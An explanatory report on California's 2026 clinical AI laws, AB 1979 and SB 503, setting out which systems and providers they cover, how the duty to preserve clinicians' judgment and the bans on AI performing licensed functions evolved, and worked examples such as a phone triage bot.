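# California's 2026 laws on AI in clinical care and what they require of hospitals

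## How AI is used in patient care and what California changed in 2026

Clinical AI is artificial intelligence used in patient care, as opposed to billing, scheduling or insurance decisions. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, read scans and draft medical notes, and some companies sell health chatbots directly to the public. On 30 September 2026 California enacted two laws on clinical AI, Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979) and Senate Bill 503 (SB 503), which take effect on 1 January 2027. Both put duties on the hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use the software, as well as the companies that build it.

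Other states have also passed laws on AI in health care. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) cites a count by the consultancy Manatt Health, which found that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026 and that 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July. There is no comprehensive federal framework, so the rules a hospital must follow depend a good deal on which state it is in.

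### The main kinds of clinical AI

The California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), a staff analysis for the floor vote on an earlier version of that bill, distinguishes two types of AI. Predictive AI is trained on a small, specific dataset and produces a prediction or recommendation. Generative AI is trained on massive datasets and produces text, images, audio or video.

Risk alerts come from predictive models, which use vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's electronic record to compute the chance that something will go wrong. The software notifies staff when that chance passes a threshold. Roughly two-thirds of US hospitals had some type of predictive model by 2023. A common target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, said in Tanner's report that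 nobody knows yet whether a sepsis algorithm needs to be 95, 80 or 70 percent accurate.

The accuracy figure is also misleading. If 20 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis, software that never raised an alarm would be 98 percent accurate, because it would be right about the other 980, but it would miss every case. Clinicians on a ward need to know how many of the 20 the alert catches and how many of the 980 it flags by mistake.

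AI image readers look for disease in X-rays, MRI and CT scans, and dentists have their own versions. A typical product checks a chest X-ray for signs of pneumonia or heart failure and sends its finding to a doctor. *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (Farouk, 2026), which sets out the California Hospital Association's case for clinical AI to legislators, lists early cancer detection first, followed by alerts for patients whose condition is deteriorating.

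Large language models, the generative systems behind products such as ChatGPT, process and generate text. A doctor can ask one to summarize ten years of a patient's records, or describe the symptoms and ask which diagnoses to consider. According to a California Assembly analysis, Google's Med-PaLM 2, now an old model, reached expert-level scores on questions from the US medical licensing examination, and physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine clinical measures. The analysis also reports that such models have produced incorrect lists of possible diagnoses and cited nonexistent research, in the same confident prose as the correct material.

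An AI scribe records or listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. This work is mostly clerical, but checking a draft for omissions is a different mental task from writing a note.

Patients can use chatbots without going through a hospital. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced ChatGPT Health, Claude for Health Care and Copilot Health, which are designed to use a person's own health information. The companies stress that these products do not diagnose or treat anyone, and present them as help with tasks such as preparing for a doctor's appointment.

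AI agents carry out tasks themselves rather than advising a person who does. In Utah, Doctronic is piloting AI that helps renew existing prescriptions, which generally requires a licensed prescriber. For now, a licensed practitioner authorizes every request. Utah's Medical Licensing Board still recommended in April 2026 that the state suspend the program pending further discussion, because the board believes a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals relatively low-risk but also said that a patient's blood tests may have changed in a way that warrants a different dose. He said the health systems he talks to are "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses.

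A second company, Hippocratic AI, builds voice agents that talk to patients on a provider's behalf to prepare them for an appointment or follow up after a procedure. Medical assistants and nurses often do this work, but it may not require a license. This matters in California because how AB 1979 applies depends on whether a task is a licensed function, meaning a clinical task that the law reserves for people with a professional license.

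In practice these categories overlap within the same computer system. A coalition that included Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which makes electronic health record software, complained in the spring that AB 1979, as then written, would force its members to inventory tools across patient records, imaging, medical devices, patient education and analytics. The coalition opposed the bill and so had reason to stress the burden, but its list fairly reflects how widely the software has spread.

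### Developers and deployers

A clinical AI product usually involves two parties, which SB 503 calls the developer and the deployer. The developer designs, codes or substantially modifies the product, and the deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that uses it. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), allows one organization to be both, as when a hospital writes its own model.

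More often, the company that sells a hospital its electronic records system also supplies the alert built into it. That company chose the training data and tested the model. The hospital decides whether to switch the alert on, which wards and patients it covers, and who has to respond when it fires.

Those decisions can matter as much for safety as the model does. In the sepsis example, suppose the alert catches 16 of the 20 patients and wrongly flags 100 others, so staff have 116 people to check. If a nurse is free to check them, the 16 get treatment sooner. With the same model on a short-staffed night shift, staff may get used to dismissing the alert, leaving the 16 no better off than they were without it.

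An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad decision. The California Assembly analysis describes a hospital that trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new arrivals were in the most danger. During testing, one of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data had died of pneumonia less often than other patients because asthma is such a serious risk factor that they automatically received more intensive care. The model correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, but using it to decide who should get that intensive care could have killed people. Its accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to examine how the hospital meant to use the output.

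The University of California, San Francisco had the same problem with scheduling software, which is not clinical AI. An algorithm estimated which patients would miss their appointments so that staff could double-book those slots. Poor and marginalized patients were double-booked more often than others. A clinic could instead have used the same estimates to decide which patients to call or offer a ride.

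Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. According to Assembly staff, it can get worse when nobody can see how a model reached its answer, when users have had too little training, and when clinicians are too rushed to weigh the advice against what they already know. Hospitals control how much training and time clinicians get, but a model's opacity is mostly due to its developer.

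None of this relieves developers of responsibility. Adding staff cannot fix a model whose training data left out the kind of patients a hospital treats. The hospital may not be able to discover the gap, because developers are generally unwilling to share the relevant documentation, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

### The older law underneath

California already had rules that apply to clinical AI, though legislators wrote them with people in mind. The main one is in the Medical Practice Act, the state's basic statute on doctors, which allows only a natural person (a human being) with a license in good standing to practice medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) concludes that AI therefore may not represent itself as a physician, diagnose a patient, or treat one.

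California's licensing boards are the state bodies that license and discipline health professionals. The Medical Practice Act created one of them, the Medical Board, to oversee physicians and surgeons, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* of a related bill. Osteopathic physicians, therapists and other health professionals have separate boards.

The Medical Practice Act allows doctors to use AI as a tool, but they must meet the standard of care, which is the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably prudent physicians would ordinarily bring to a similar case at the time. The Act does not require an in-person meeting or a live conversation before a diagnosis. It also does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, although a 2024 statute requires a disclaimer on some messages that generative AI writes to patients.

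Doctors are judged against what careful colleagues would do, so the standard changes as practice changes. A doctor who follows a mistaken alert is not automatically excused because software produced it; the issue is whether a careful colleague would have followed it too. If prudent doctors routinely consult a certain tool, a doctor who ignores it may one day have to justify that decision.

To prescribe a drug in California, a physician needs an appropriate prior examination of the patient and a medical reason for the drug. A pilot like Utah's might eventually lead to an agent that renews prescriptions with no clinician involved. In California, such an agent would conflict with this rule even without the 2026 laws.

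A different agency, the State Department of Public Health, licenses and regulates hospitals, other health facilities and clinics, and violating those licensing provisions is generally a crime, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026).

The state could therefore regulate doctors and facilities, but software had no license to revoke. The rules on who may practice medicine, and how carefully, applied only indirectly to a hospital that bought a poor alert system or used a decent one on a ward where nobody was free to respond.

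### The decisions of 30 September 2026

The legislature ended its session on 31 August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom then had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills on his desk, and any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On 30 September, he signed two bills on AI in patient care and vetoed two related ones.

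- AB 1979, which he signed, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgment (their own decision about a patient, which may depart from what the software advises), bars them from having AI perform licensed functions on its own or direct unlicensed staff in them, and puts health care chatbots under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, the state's medical privacy law.
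- SB 503, which he also signed, requires developers and deployers to identify and reduce the risk of biased impact, meaning worse access, quality of care or outcomes for a person because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.
- AB 2575, which he vetoed, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical software and barred developers and hospitals from escaping liability on the ground that a clinician had failed to override it.
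- SB 903, which he vetoed as well, would have restricted AI in mental health care, so that software could score a patient's questionnaire but a licensed professional would have to interpret the result.

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) contains the text of AB 1979 as enacted, and CalMatters' digest of AB 2575 contains that bill's liability clause. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac compared the four decisions and found that California strengthened the requirement that judgment stay with the clinician, but the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm failed. Newsom said he objected to AB 2575 because it would leave the Labor Commissioner to settle questions of clinical standards. He thought SB 903 was too broad and invited further work on it.

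SB 503 met almost no opposition in its final votes, passing the Assembly 70 to 1 and winning final Senate approval 39 to 0. AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, met more. The April version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of clinical software, and in May the California Hospital Association urged Assembly members to vote no. The final version required "reasonable steps" to preserve a clinician's ability to exercise judgment, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral.

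Labor unions pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills, most of them about work in general, and he signed seven. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that the two he refused would both have protected health care workers, and that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, named health care as the area where the unions still had work to do.

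The final text of SB 503 requires hospitals to regularly monitor any AI system with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impact, and to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Short accounts of the new laws can be inaccurate. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the signing-day announcement, describes the bias rule as a duty on developers and leaves out hospitals. GovBuddy's summary of SB 503 includes an annual report that deployers would owe to a state department, but the final text on the same page contains no such duty.

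## Which AI systems and which providers the California laws cover

Most of the duties in AB 1979 and SB 503 apply only to clinical decision support systems. Both laws define these as AI systems that produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" that aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. AB 1979 also contains two bans that apply to AI of any kind. Neither law takes effect until January 2027, so no court has interpreted these terms yet.

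### The shared definition

To be covered, software must first count as AI. AB 1979 uses the definition in the Health and Safety Code, and SB 503 uses the one in the Government Code. The Medical Board of California describes AI under AB 1979 as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Both generative systems and a model that learned to predict sepsis from past patients' records fit that description.

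It is less clear whether the laws cover software that applies fixed rules. Suppose a hospital committee sets the records system to page a nurse whenever a patient's temperature passes 38.5°C and heart rate passes 110. People wrote that rule and the software only applies it, so it is doubtful that the software "infers" anything. AB 2575, one of the bills Newsom vetoed, defined a clinical decision support system as a "computerized system or tool", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That wording did not require the system to use AI. The contrast makes it somewhat more likely that the two enacted laws exclude fixed rules, though the wording of a separate, vetoed bill is weak evidence.

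The five kinds of output cover most of what clinical software produces, including risk scores, labels on a scan and suggested drugs. The word "aids" also covers software whose output a doctor weighs only lightly before making the final decision. Neither law sets a minimum level of risk.

The decision must concern timing, diagnosis or treatment, which is narrower than legislators first proposed. In July 2026, AB 1979 still covered output that informed the "provision, timing, or course of patient care". A score that predicts which patients are likely to fall would clearly have been covered. Under the final wording, a hospital could argue that a bed alarm is a precaution and not treatment.

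In 2025, SB 503 applied to AI that supported "health care resource allocation" as well as clinical decisions, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 503* (2025). The final law drops that phrase, so it probably doesn't cover software that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need next week. But software that ranks patients for the last intensive care bed still aids a decision about treatment.

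The operative text of SB 503, in GovBuddy's copy, includes timing of care. The official digest printed above the final text mentions only diagnosis and treatment, but the operative text is the law. The difference matters for tools that only change the order in which patients are seen.

### The exclusions and their limit

Both laws exclude systems for booking, canceling and rescheduling appointments, appointment reminders, patient education, pre-visit materials and preparation, and payment processing. The July version of AB 1979 had no such list. Reed Smith's summary of the exclusions leaves out patient education and pre-visit preparation, although both final texts list them.

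The exclusions apply only "to the extent" that the system can perform the task independently without needing a professional license. A bot that offers a patient the next free slot is doing receptionist work, which needs no license. If the same bot asks about the patient's chest pain and decides that the appointment can wait until Thursday, it is assessing the patient, and the exclusion probably no longer covers that part of its work. Similarly, a general leaflet on diet and diabetes is patient education, but telling a particular patient to change an insulin dose is treatment.

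The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a hospital should classify each function of a product separately. This will be awkward for products that handle booking and symptoms in a single conversation.

The list of excluded tasks is also loosely worded. It is more natural to read the items as separate exclusions, because one of them, payment processing, is not a kind of appointment management. But the tasks follow the words "appointment management such as", so a strict reader could conclude that patient education is excluded only when it is part of managing an appointment.

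### The providers covered

AB 1979 and SB 503 apply to the same four kinds of provider. SB 503 calls them deployers when they use a clinical decision support system.

- A health facility admits patients for 24 hours or longer. DHCS's *Establecimientos de salud con licencia que califican bajo la inscripción*, a Spanish-language page from the state's Department of Health Care Services, lists general hospitals, psychiatric hospitals and skilled nursing facilities among the types.
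- A clinic is an organized outpatient facility whose patients stay less than 24 hours. The statute, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1200*, includes community and free clinics as well as surgical, dialysis and rehabilitation clinics.
- A physician's office is the office of a physician in solo practice.
- An office of a group practice belongs to two or more physicians who have formed a partnership, a professional corporation or a nonprofit corporation.

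The laws have no size threshold, so they cover a doctor who works alone as well as a large hospital system. The steps that count as "reasonable" may differ between the two.

The list does not include retail pharmacies or ambulance companies. It also leaves out businesses that only give advice on staying healthy, provided the advice does not amount to practicing medicine, because they are not clinics under section 1200, as published by Public.Law.

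It is unclear whether the laws cover dentists in private practice. Dentists are not physicians, so neither office definition covers them, but a dental practice might count as a clinic because section 1200 mentions outpatient dental treatment. SB 503 also refers to a second definition of "clinic", in section 1200.1, which AB 1979 does not cite, so the two laws may differ slightly on which outpatient sites they cover.

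AB 1979 protects the judgment of a much larger group of clinicians than physicians alone. It uses the term "health care provider" for anyone with a license or certificate under the state's main body of law on health professions, which includes nurses. A hospital's duty therefore extends to the nurse who answers a sepsis alert.

### Insurers and the 2024 law

The clinical AI provisions of both laws do not cover health insurers, even when their software affects which treatment a patient gets. An earlier law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, applies to them. It covers health care service plans, which the Department of Managed Health Care licenses, and disability insurers, a category in California law that includes health insurers.

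SB 1120 covers utilization review, the process in which an insurer checks whether the care a doctor requests is medically necessary. Brown and Grimm (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025* that a health plan may not deny, delay or modify care based solely on an AI algorithm, and that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional must decide medical necessity. The law appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, according to *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick.

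Some providers will have to follow both sets of rules. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) describes the standards as covering insurers and "their contracted entities". A medical group that reviews requests for an insurer would then follow SB 1120 for that work, and AB 1979 and SB 503 when it uses AI to treat its own patients. It is less clear whether the 2026 laws also apply to the review work. They might, because the group is a covered provider and a judgment that a treatment is unnecessary is at least related to treatment.

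### Where the two laws differ

AB 1979's duty to preserve clinicians' judgment applies only to clinical decision support systems. It also bans AI from performing licensed functions independently and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. These two bans apply to any "tool, system, or device that includes artificial intelligence", so a hospital can breach them with a product that doesn't meet the definition of decision support if it uses the product for work that requires a license. The bans do not stop trainees from using AI in a supervised program that leads to a license.

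AB 1979 exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. The examples in GovBuddy's copy of the final text are automated messages about updates to a patient's record, reminders, and help for patients looking for information. SB 503 has no equivalent exemption, so a documentation tool that meets the shared definition is still subject to the bias rules.

Read literally, the exemption may not cover some of the documentation tools that legislators presumably had in mind. Early versions exempted "artificial intelligence" used for documentation, but legislators later changed this to "automated decision systems", according to digests collected by CalMatters. AB 1979 defines an automated decision system as a process that issues "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace a human decision. Software that drafts three paragraphs of clinical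 notes does not obviously fit this definition. This probably matters little in practice, since drafting a note for a doctor to correct and sign is not one of the banned uses.

SB 503 covers less software than AB 1979's bans do, but it also puts duties on developers. A hospital counts as a developer if it produces or "substantially modifies" a decision support system meant for "commercial or public use". A hospital clearly qualifies if it builds a sepsis model, or substantially rewrites a vendor's model, and sells the result to other hospitals. The law does not define how much change is substantial, but retraining a model on local patients' data seems more likely to count than raising its alert threshold.

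A hospital that builds a model only for its own wards is harder to classify. Internal use does not sound like "commercial or public use", which suggests that the hospital is not a developer. Yet SB 503 excuses a deployer that "also serves as a developer" from producing most of the required documentation when the system is for internal use and equivalent information is readily available to it. That exception would be unnecessary if internal systems never made a hospital a developer. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, so a cautious hospital would assume that it is a developer and rely on the exception.

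SB 503 also covers only systems "developed for use by deployers". A diagnostic tool that a hospital licenses meets that condition, but a general chatbot that a doctor asks about a rash may not, because its maker built it for anyone to use. AB 1979 has no such limit, and its duty on professional judgment could apply when the doctor uses that chatbot.

### Six products under the definitions

| Product | Clinical decision support system? | Reason |
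|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Yes, if a trained model produces it; doubtful for a fixed rule | It predicts an illness and prompts earlier treatment |
| X-ray triage tool | Yes | It classifies scans and changes the timing of care |
| Chart summarizer | Doubtful | A summary may or may not be an "analysis" |
| AI scribe | Probably not, unless it adds clinical suggestions | It records decisions that the clinician has already made |
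| Booking bot | No, unless it assesses symptoms | Both laws exclude appointment management |
| Insurer's claims model | No | Insurers are not covered providers; SB 1120 applies |

The sepsis alert is close to the standard case of a decision support system, which Reed Smith describes generally as software that sends clinicians notifications or alerts based on a patient's electronic record. The statutory definition covers only systems that use AI, but it does not require an alert or an electronic record.

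An X-ray triage tool might move a scan with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. Even if the radiologist never sees the software's label, the new order changes how soon the patient gets care. A tool that cleared normal scans with no radiologist reading them would be making a diagnosis on its own and could fall under AB 1979's ban.

The chart summarizer is the hardest of the six to classify. "Summary" is not among the five outputs in the definition, and a program that retrieves every potassium result from the past year does little more than search. But condensing ten years of records into a page requires selecting what matters, and a doctor may base a diagnosis on that selection. A summarizer that adds "possible untreated heart failure" is plainly covered. When the California Hospital Association opposed AB 1979 in May, Farouk told legislators that tools that "sort,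 prioritize, and surface" patient information almost always involve a clinical decision support system. The association had a reason to make the bill sound broad, and the definition has changed since then, but its argument still makes it harder for hospitals to say that such software is only a filing aid.

Farouk's list of affected products also included a discharge summary written by an AI scribe. Under the final text, coverage depends largely on where the content comes from. If the doctor tells the patient that she has bronchitis and the scribe writes this down, the software has recorded a decision. If the scribe adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, or proposes a drug, it has made a recommendation, and that function meets the definition. Many notes have a section for the doctor's assessment and plan, where it may be hard to tell from the finished draft which content the doctor stated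 and which the scribe added.

The University of California, San Francisco's double-booking algorithm disadvantaged poor patients most. SB 503's bias rules would probably not cover a similar system today because the law excludes booking software, even though double-booked patients may wait longer for care. Other discrimination laws could still apply, since SB 503 does not displace them.

The laws do not cover an insurer's claims model, even though its output may well be an evaluation related to treatment. An insurer is not a deployer, and a company that builds the model for insurers has not developed it "for use by deployers". Hospitals' own software for preparing and submitting claims generally counts as payment processing, which both laws exclude.

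## Keeping medical decisions with licensed clinicians

AB 1979 imposes one duty and two bans on hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The duty, which concerns clinicians' judgment, is much weaker than the rule the California Nurses Association first proposed. One of the bans, on AI that performs licensed functions independently, was added late, and taking reasonable steps is not a defense to violating it.

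### The duty to preserve judgment

The final text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires a hospital to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". This applies whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs the provider's care of a patient. The law does not list the steps or require a hospital to record them.

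"Retains the ability" refers to what clinicians are free to do, which may differ from what they do. Suppose a sepsis alert recommends antibiotics and a doctor thinks the patient's fever has another cause. The hospital must leave her able to decline. If she accepts every recommendation without reading it, she still has the ability to disagree, so her habit alone does not put the hospital in breach. The hospital would face much greater legal risk if the software gave her no way to decline, or if managers punished doctors who did.

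Workload is a harder case. A doctor with ten seconds for each alert can press "decline" but has no time to work out whether she should. There is a good argument that she has lost the ability to exercise judgment, but the law sets no minimum review time, and the hospital could answer that she was always able to decline.

The words "reasonable steps" mean that the hospital's effort matters as well as the result. A hospital that trains its staff and gives them a working way to override the software may have complied even if one supervisor orders a nurse to follow the software against her judgment. But a hospital that has done nothing could be in breach before any clinician's judgment is overridden.

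The duty protects clinicians only when they act within their scope of practice, the work their license allows. A nurse who doubts the software's choice of drug can use her own judgment in assessing the patient and raise the problem with a doctor, but AB 1979 does not let her prescribe a different drug.

### The two bans and the exception for trainees

A hospital may not use AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Without this ban, a hospital might try to save money by replacing a clinician with an unlicensed assistant who relies on software for clinical knowledge. "Guide" is broad and probably includes suggestions that the assistant is free to ignore. The ban appears in the operative text but not in the official digest printed above the final text.

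The ban does not cover tasks that need no license. If an assistant may lawfully take a patient's blood pressure, software may show the assistant where to put the cuff. AB 1979 does not specify which tasks need a license, so a hospital has to check the laws on medicine, nursing and the other professions.

The other ban applies when AI "independently" performs a licensed function, but the law does not define "independently." A hospital would clearly breach the ban if its software read a chest X-ray and sent the patient home without anyone looking at the scan, but it would not breach it if the software drafted a reading and a radiologist checked it. Most disputes will probably involve cursory human checks.

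Both bans apply no matter how good the software is. A hospital may not let its X-ray software make a diagnosis alone, even if thorough testing has shown that the software is more accurate than the hospital's radiologists.

For doctors' work, the ban mostly confirms the Medical Practice Act, which already allows only licensed human beings to practice medicine. Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh raised this overlap on 15 June, according to a hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1979, replied that official guidelines did point to the same rule but that people were confused about whether AI was a provider or a product. The ban mainly adds to existing law by applying directly to the hospital that deploys the software and by covering nursing and the other licensed professions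 in the same words.

Both bans have an exception for trainees. A nursing student has no license, so without the exception a teaching hospital could break the law by letting software guide her through a patient assessment. Hospitals had complained in June that the bill might disrupt medical education, and legislators added the exception on 2 July. *Bill Analysis* (2026), from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which oversees therapists, explains that the exception lets people working toward a license use AI in a supervised course of study.

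The exception does not cover a medical assistant who is not working toward a license, even if a nurse supervises the assistant closely. The duty to protect professional judgment also still applies, so a hospital that gives a student AI software must protect the judgment of the licensed clinician who supervises the student.

### How a ban on AI became a duty to take reasonable steps

The 19 March version barred hospitals from using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment". According to Assembly Health Committee staff, this included assessing patients, educating them and their families, and handing a patient over to a colleague. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a March fact sheet, argued that employers were using AI to replace nurses or reduce the skill in their work. It said Nvidia and Hippocratic AI had promoted AI agents as $9-an-hour replacements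 for registered nurses.

The association also rejected the usual compromise of keeping a "human in the loop", arguing that it lets AI make the substantive decision and leaves the clinician to supervise or sign off. It wanted a "human in command", meaning that the licensed clinician still makes the decision. Assembly privacy committee staff also quote its argument about accountability, which is that AI systems hold no license and owe patients no duties, and that no licensing board can discipline them for a mistake.

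The nurses' favorite example was the handover at the end of a shift. Catherine Kennedy, the association's president, told senators that she does more than summarize the chart. She decides what the next nurse needs to know and may have noticed changes by sight, touch or smell that never reached the record. This is a good objection to software that writes the handover alone. It is weaker against software that drafts it for the nurse to correct, although correcting drafts also takes time.

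Bonta also expected federal cuts to leave more patients uninsured and hospitals short of funds, and feared that hospitals would then use AI as a cheap substitute for staff. Mark Farouk of the California Hospital Association replied that hospitals wanted medical professionals to keep the final decision and were using AI to assist them.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected that the March wording would bar AI from patient assessment and clinical documentation even under a doctor's direct supervision. On 7 April the Assembly Health Committee narrowed the ban to AI that hospitals used "to replace" professional judgment. The ban no longer excluded AI from clinical judgment altogether, which left room for tools that assist. But "replace" was vague. If a doctor used to estimate a patient's risk herself and now reads it off a screen, the software might have replaced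 her judgment or only informed it.

A coalition that included Epic and Kaiser Permanente argued that this vagueness would amount to a ban on AI in health care. The coalition agreed that AI should "augment provider expertise", but warned that the bill would take away useful tools, add to clinicians' administrative work and make care less accessible. It said patients with complex conditions would suffer most. The complaint about vagueness was sound, but the claim of a ban was exaggerated because the text already exempted documentation that needed no professional judgment.

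On 21 April the Assembly privacy committee replaced the ban with two requirements. Hospitals had to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely on" the output of a clinical decision support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

"Solely" was easier to apply than "replace" but also easier to satisfy, because a decision based on the software and one minor observation was not based solely on the software. The separate requirement to exercise judgment made up for this. It was close to the nurses' idea of a human in command, and the hospitals disliked it most.

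Farouk called the obligation "structurally unenforceable" in May, because it would make the hospital legally responsible for something only the clinician could do. He had a point, since a hospital cannot see a doctor's reasoning, and her signature looks the same whether or not she thought about the patient. But the hospital has a good deal of influence over whether she does, because it decides how many patients she sees and how the software presents its advice.

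His position also shifted awkwardly. In June he told senators that clinicians were already exercising judgment "on every output". That assurance isn't worth much unless hospitals can know it is true, and if they can, they can presumably do something to ensure it.

A second objection was that the "solely" rule conflicted with California's Data Exchange Framework, which requires hospitals to share patient records. Farouk argued that hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on the software that gathers and presents those records. This objection was less convincing because a hospital can share records without letting software make the decision, though it would be difficult to prove what a clinician relied on.

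In mid-June legislators changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", as the successive digests collected by CalMatters show. The amendment removed the requirement, which the nurses had wanted, that somebody think about the software's advice, and left a duty that hospitals could realistically meet. The hospital association still opposed the bill. In a letter of 24 June, Farouk argued that standards of care and licensing boards already dealt with professional judgment.

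The Senate Health Committee made the largest compromise on 1 July. Its amendments removed the "solely" rule and a definition of "clinical decision" that expressly included patient assessment and education. They also softened "ensure" to "take reasonable steps to ensure". In exchange, they added the ban on AI that performs licensed functions independently. They also widened the scope of the duty on judgment from decisions that a professional reviewed and approved to all care that the software's output informs.

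The effect is clearest in the case of a doctor who approves the software's treatment plan without reading it.

| Version | Main rule | Is the hospital in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity requiring professional judgment | Yes, because it may not use the software for this at all |
| 9 April | No AI to replace professional judgment | Probably |
| 23 April | No decision based solely on the output, and a professional must exercise judgment | Yes, on both counts |
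| 17 June | No decision based solely on the output, and a professional must retain the ability to exercise judgment | Probably, because the decision rested on the output alone |
| Final | Reasonable steps to preserve the ability, and no independent performance of licensed functions | Probably not, if she was free to read the plan and refuse it |

Under the "solely" rule, a hospital could not leave any clinical decision entirely to decision support software, whether or not the decision required a license. After the July trade, the final law allows this for decisions that are not licensed functions. The change weakens the nurses' protection in the case they used to argue for the bill. Hippocratic AI's products include one agent that introduces patients to dialysis and another that gives lifestyle tips to people with chronic conditions. If such work needs no license, AB 1979 does not stop a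 hospital from giving it to the software.

Legislators described the bill differently. Bonta told the June hearing that it would prevent any decision based on software alone, without the professional. Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired that hearing, said the bill did not require a human to make every decision. Bonta's account was closer to the June draft, which still contained the "solely" rule, while Cabaldon's fits the law as enacted.

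The July amendments ended most of the organized opposition. In the transcript of that hearing, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Health* (2026), Farouk announces that the hospital association will move to neutral but is still concerned about the definition of a clinical decision support system. Kaiser and the California Medical Association also moved to neutral, although Kaiser was still reviewing the amendments. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, but the full Assembly had passed the stricter version 48 to 15 in May. Legislators later narrowed the definition, and the California Hospital Association stayed neutral.

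Epic did not speak at the July hearing. State boards still listed it as an opponent in August, but they also listed Kaiser and the hospital association, so the lists were out of date and do not show what Epic thought of the final wording. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, remained opposed at the hearing while it studied the amendments.

### An example: software that rates a caller's symptoms

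Suppose an unlicensed assistant answers the phone at a clinic and types each caller's symptoms into an AI system, which rates the call "emergency", "today" or "this week". A 58-year-old man reports nausea and an aching jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack. The system rates his call "this week", and the assistant books him for Thursday.

The bans apply only if rating the urgency of symptoms is a licensed function, and AB 1979 does not specify whether it is. There is a good case that it is, because it involves assessing a patient. The California Legislature's *SB 903*, a staff analysis of the vetoed mental health bill, defines triage as assessing a person's symptoms to determine matters such as urgency. The nurses also treat assessment as central to their licensed work. The rest of this example assumes that a license is required.

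On that assumption, the clinic has broken the ban on directing unlicensed staff, because the software guided the assistant through a licensed function. This would be true even if the rating had been right. If she only read the rating off the screen, the software arguably also performed the assessment independently, since she contributed nothing to it.

The duty to preserve a licensed provider's judgment gives this caller little protection, because no provider was caring for him when the assistant booked the appointment. A clinic that considered only that duty would miss the main legal problem with its phone line.

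The clinic could keep the assistant but limit her job to writing down symptoms and passing every call to a nurse. She would not see a rating or tell the caller how long to wait, so she would be collecting information for someone else to assess.

Now suppose a nurse takes the call and sees the same rating. She hears that the man is short of breath, rejects "this week" and sends for an ambulance. Neither ban applies, because the nurse is licensed and made the decision herself, with the software as one source of advice, but the clinic still has a duty to preserve her judgment. It should make sure she can change the rating, and it would be unwise to penalize her for frequently disagreeing with the software.

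The clinic might still have complied with AB 1979 if the nurse had accepted the rating, because she had the ability to reject it. Whether a careful nurse would have rejected it is a question about the standard of care, which AB 1979 does not address.

A clinic might also try to save money by having the assistant take the calls and a nurse approve the software's ratings in a batch at the end of the shift. By then, the man with the aching jaw has been at home for hours. The nurse's approval comes too late to affect what he was told, so it probably would not bring the clinic into compliance with either ban. The clinic would have a much better case if the nurse considered each rating before the assistant answered the caller.

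### How much human involvement is enough

The timing of the nurse's review is one test of whether software acts "independently". SB 903 and the Utah prescription pilot, two other attempts to define that limit, show what else may matter.

SB 903 would have barred AI from interacting with therapy clients independently, making therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions, or generating treatment plans without professional review, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. The bill would also have barred companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

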